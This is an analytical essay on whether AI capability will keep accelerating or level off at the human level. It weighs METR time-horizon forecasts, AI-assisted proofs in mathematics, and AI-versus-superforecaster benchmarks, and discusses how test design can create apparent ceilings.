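A published forecast gives better evidence about the shape of the trajectory than a fit to past data, because nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a good example because it came with a range. The 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, which Cotra raised to 24 hours to allow for recent acceleration.

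Within weeks, Opus 4.6 seemed to make that forecast obsolete. It had already reached half the forecast value with ten months of the year left, and it solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In March, Cotra raised the guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

The original forecast has done better so far. METR's November figure of 27 hours is about a quarter of the revised guess. METR measured public models on new tasks, and Cotra had warned that METR might not be able to build tasks hard enough to show the true level. But the revision relied heavily on one very uncertain estimate, which is a poor reason to abandon a trend.

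Someone could easily read a slowdown into the same figures. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November 2026 gives a doubling time of 7.7 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. But starting from Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 gives a doubling time of 4.9 months, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate 3.6. Their estimate is the best of the three, because the other two compare single results from different sets of tasks and so mix changes in AI with changes in the test. On that evidence, the predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026.

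Forecasters have also overestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI might reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. It did not, and even Opus 4.5 fell short three months later.

The AI Futures Project's record depends on what is measured. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In July they raised this to about 75%. But Naam compared the scenario's time horizons at 80% success with figures from inside AI companies, and found them 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

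Then in November Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Their main source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

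They responded by moving their dates earlier, and all of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A result so unlikely under a model is a good reason to doubt the model, but also to check the measurement. METR's plausible range for the total speed-up was a factor of 1.3 to 3. If the true figure was 1.3 and AI was responsible for the same share, AI's contribution would be a factor of only about 1.2.

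Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) showed that the chart METR could publish is also fitted well by a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than a doubling. nostalgebraist suspects that the change at Anthropic is the same gain from reasoning that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later. If so, AI's help with research may have contributed little to it.

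### Tests that can separate the curves

Moss's test leaves out individual results and checks how well each curve predicts them. A curve can do this well and still be wrong about next year, because the missing results come from the same period as the others. A better test leaves out the latest dates, for example by fitting every curve to results up to the end of 2025 and scoring its predictions for 2026.

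How long the test takes depends on how quickly the curves separate. Suppose METR's result has a typical error of a factor of two, and a forecaster starts out thinking Moss's straight line and quadratic are equally likely. For November, the straight line gives 21 hours and the quadratic about 40, so the reported figure of 27 shifts the odds only to about 52 to 48 in favour of the straight line. A year later, the straight line gives about 145 hours and the quadratic about 730. A result equal to either prediction would favour that curve by about 15 to 1.

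For the test to work, forecasters need to settle details in advance, such as which version of the tasks counts, whether internal models are eligible, and what success rate is required. Otherwise, those who predicted a slowdown could cite the 7.7-month doubling time, while those who predicted continued acceleration could cite the 3.6-month one. Forecasters should also publish a range, as Cotra did, because readers can't tell from a single date how surprising a miss is.

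Harder tasks reduce the error where the curves differ most. In January METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which noticeably narrowed the confidence intervals for the strongest models. Researchers should also run older models on the new tasks. If those models still follow the old trend, a bend in the line is more likely to come from AI than from the change of test. Plotting long and short tasks separately would test Lewis's explanation directly. If the 2024 bend disappears when the short tasks are removed, it probably came from the join between the two sets.

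A single reliable result far outside one curve's predicted range would do the most to distinguish the trajectories, compared with three more popular kinds of evidence. For example, a time horizon above 730 hours would rule out the saturating curve that Moss fitted, though not an S-curve with a higher ceiling. The popular kinds cannot settle the question, however much evidence accumulates. A closer fit to past points mostly reflects how many adjustable parameters a curve has. Agreement between two indices means little if both contain the same kinds of test. Results from more models at today's level would clarify where AI is now, but add almost nothing about a ceiling that AI is still far below.

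## Is there a limit at the human level?

Past scores cannot show whether AI will follow curve C and stay below people, so the case for that curve depends on reasons to expect a limit at the human level. People have offered three: AI learns from human work, machines only recombine what people give them, and trained people already do some tasks nearly as well as possible.

### Learning from human work

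Language models start by learning to predict text that people wrote, and it seems natural that an imitator cannot do better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose k chess players supply equal shares of the training data, and a model reproduces their mixture of moves perfectly. The model's expected score is then the average of theirs:

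R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k

An average is never higher than the best player's score, so this model cannot beat the best player.

The proof assumes that the model picks each move as often as the players did. A setting called *temperature* can make it favour its most likely choice instead. In the usual version, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. In this invented example, half of the players find the best move and the others make one of two mistakes:

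| Temperature | Best move | First mistake | Second mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

A low temperature works like a vote among the players, and a mistake that only some of them make loses the vote.

Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of online chess games by players below a certain rating, without giving the models the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players make more similar moves, which leaves fewer individual mistakes for low-temperature sampling to remove. They also warn that removing mistakes is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

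Models can gain more by combining what different people know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on simulated experts' statements about invented facts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right, because the experts' wrong answers differed. A model can also learn law mainly from lawyers and cryptography mainly from cryptographers, if each group writes mostly about its own subject. If one expert knows a person's home city and another knows which country that city is in, a model that learned from both may be able to name the person's country, which neither expert could.

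The Go program AlphaGo Zero is evidence against curve C even if the curve's ceiling is raised to what humanity knows collectively. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that human data "may impose a ceiling", and tested the idea with two networks of the same design. One learned to predict experts' moves from human games, and the other learned by playing against itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting what people would play, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

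Self-play avoids the ceiling because the moves the network learns from get better as the network does. In each position, the network suggests moves and a search program explores where they lead, usually finding a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to no longer depending on human knowledge.

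A system that starts from human games isn't limited to the human level either, as long as it also learns in other ways. AlphaGo Master used human data and still became much stronger than the best professionals.

Self-play needs a rule that decides who won. Companies can train language models in a similar way on problems with checkable answers, but no program can decide which of two funeral speeches is better. Where only people can judge the answers, the argument that human data limits models to the human level still has some force, though even then a model may outdo each individual it learned from.

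### Recombining and creating

In 2017 Liu and colleagues gave a different reason to rank machines below people. Their system has seven grades, and people are in the fifth, which requires the ability to create new knowledge. They put AlphaGo in the third, even though it had just beaten Lee Sedol. Google had not let it play online, which kept it out of the fourth grade, but the important difference between AlphaGo and people was creativity.

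They argued that AlphaGo relied on human data and followed rules that people had set. Its games were new, but a program can produce something new without anyone calling it creative. For example, a program could multiply 361 pairs of random numbers between 1 million and 100 million, one pair for each point on a Go board. The resulting list of products would probably never have appeared before.

This comparison leaves out that AlphaGo's moves won. Most new sequences of Go moves lose, whereas any list the multiplication program produces will do. The point about rules also applies equally to Lee Sedol, who was following the same rules.

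Liu and colleagues said it would be more defensible to call AlphaGo innovative if it could obtain its own data, program itself and learn from simulated games without human help. By October 2017 AlphaGo Zero met most of this condition, although people had written its learning program. Even the version that beat Lee Sedol had improved by playing against itself after studying human games. Their grading system has a sixth grade above people, in which abilities grow without limit, and they thought that humans or other systems might eventually reach it. The grading system therefore gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level.

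The mathematics of late 2026 is a better test of creativity than Go, because mathematicians had wanted these results for decades. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that the model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

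The same month, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, the subject of *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) by Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, keeps some smaller part of the space within itself, much as a spinning globe keeps its axis in place. The model found a transformation that doesn't, with an argument five pages long. It is hard to describe this as anything but the creation of new knowledge.

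The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows in more detail how a person and a machine can share the work. Prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one, become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number, and the hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits the error in that estimate.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises an account by Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked on the proof with Claude. Alpöge began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the search towards one where two ideas might combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

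The result was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. As Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, the computer does not check that the final statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Experts have to do that. A day after the announcement, two organisations that work on Lean endorsed the proof.

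Nobody has a version that people can read. Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Reading it at 40 pages a day would take 17 years.

On a chart, the Riemann proof belongs on the line for people working with AI, while the invariant subspace result is closer to AI working alone. People working without AI may not have been far behind on the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing The Verge, mentions a separate proof of a more general version, made without AI and announced the same day.

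Human proofs combine known ideas in new ways, and a sceptic can still say that these proofs do only that. But if combining known ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an AI's reliance on it is no reason to expect a limit at the human level.

However, people chose all four problems, so solving them doesn't show that a machine can decide which questions deserve decades of work. In METR's tests, AI designed new evaluations poorly, which suggests that this kind of judgement is still a weakness.

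Four successes also aren't enough to draw a trend line, because companies rarely say how many problems their models failed to solve. Mathematicians could agree on a list of open problems each January and count in December how many were solved by AI alone, by people alone and by the two together.

### Tasks that may have a natural limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI has far surpassed people at chess but will rarely do so in real-world thinking. Chess rewards fast calculation. In many other areas, they think, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and people are already close to the lowest possible error rate. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their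 own interests.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasts, shows how such a limit works. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says f, then

expected score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can reduce only the first part. For an event with a 70% chance, the second part is 0.21. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, so even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.01 better.

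However, the limit depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose closer study would split these 70% events into two equal groups, with chances of 95% and 45%. For a forecaster who can tell the groups apart, the limit falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. People may be close to the limit for the information they have time to read, while an AI that reads far more has a lower limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if people are close to both limits.

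ForecastBench, a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the leading models were then only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience. In October 2025 Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead. They cited the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10–15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two.

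Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

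The human baseline in this comparison is weak. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

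A second problem is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been given, and that none did reliably better after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it. Most of these models' accuracy on market questions therefore comes from the people who set the price.

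The published scores can also mislead anyone who plots them over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. The scale's reference point had moved because the question pool got harder, so a chart of the scores would make people appear to get worse. The same adjustment applies to everyone, so it doesn't change who is ahead on a given date.

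The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human data by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
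| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individual professionals did better than the averages suggest. Four of the ten beat every AI system, even though there were 274 systems and therefore many more chances for a lucky high score. In another Metaculus competition, the summer cup, an AI system was in first place on 20 August, and AI held five of the top ten places. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, but now considers it close. (de Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems.)

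Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has therefore held up so far. But two nearly level seasons are too few to tell whether the table shows curve C or the last seasons before AI passes people. If chance is the limit, the gap should stay near zero as AI improves. If AI starts winning by clear margins, people were further from the limit than the two researchers thought.

Their prediction about persuasion is much harder to check. In the tests they discuss, people were asked to give up small sums at most, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity, and many people donate to charity anyway. Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves. The essay *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions, but nobody can settle the one about persuasion without a better test.

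### A limit on ability or a limit on the test

Forecasts are scored against what actually happens, but in most other tests people write the questions and judge the answers. Relying on people in this way can produce a line that looks like curve C even if AI's ability keeps growing.

Suppose the official answers to 8 questions out of 100 are wrong. An AI that answers every question correctly scores 92. A human expert who shares the question-writers' mistaken beliefs gets those 8 points, and scores 95 by also answering 87 of the other 92 questions correctly. The AI's score will stay below the expert's however much the AI improves.

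Human judges can create a similar limit. Suppose they always notice when an AI's work is worse than an expert's, but choose at random when it is better, because they can't follow the work. The AI's win rate will rise from zero to 50% and stay there. Similarly, without a computer to check the Riemann proof, no referee could have judged its 250,000 pages, and a chart of accepted proofs would have shown no progress.

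| Cause of the limit | What the chart shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The test has a maximum score | AI and the best people bunch together at the top | Add harder questions and see whether the scores spread out |
| Some official answers are wrong | AI levels off below 100%, and unrelated models miss the same questions | Ask experts to recheck those questions |
| Judges can't recognise better work | AI's win rate against experts settles near 50% | Use results that need no judge, such as a checked proof |
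| Chance limits everyone | AI, people and mixed teams level off together | See whether extra information helps any of them |
| AI lacks the ability | AI levels off while the best people keep scoring higher | Repeat with new questions and differently built systems |

The cap on Liu and Shi's AI IQ scale is an example of the first row. Narayanan and Kapoor compare solving a benchmark to climbing what seems to be the highest peak and finding a higher one behind it. On a chart, the line flattens each time AI solves a benchmark and rises again only when somebody builds a harder test.

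Only the last row supports the usual meaning of curve C, that machines can't do what people can. The fourth row also describes a real limit, but it applies to people as much as to machines.

### Where AI stands in each field

AI passed the best human players in chess and Go long ago, and programs have kept improving since. AI usually matches or beats skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. In mathematics, it has solved problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve, though nobody has compared AI with mathematicians on a list of problems fixed in advance.

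On short-term forecasting questions, AI and top human forecasters perform about equally well. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI already equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. It is less clear how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are hard to score because only one of the possible election results will happen.

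AI is still behind humans on METR's judgement tasks and physical work. There is no agreed measure for choosing research problems, persuading people against their own interests, or running a project with other people over many months.

AI has mostly surpassed people on tasks where a computer or a set of rules can decide whether an answer is right. This could be because AI's judgement is weaker, since companies can train models much more easily on checkable answers. It could also be because human judges may miss good work when they score the other tasks. Judging errors can't explain AI's poor results in physical work, though, because anyone can see whether a robot has made a cup of coffee.
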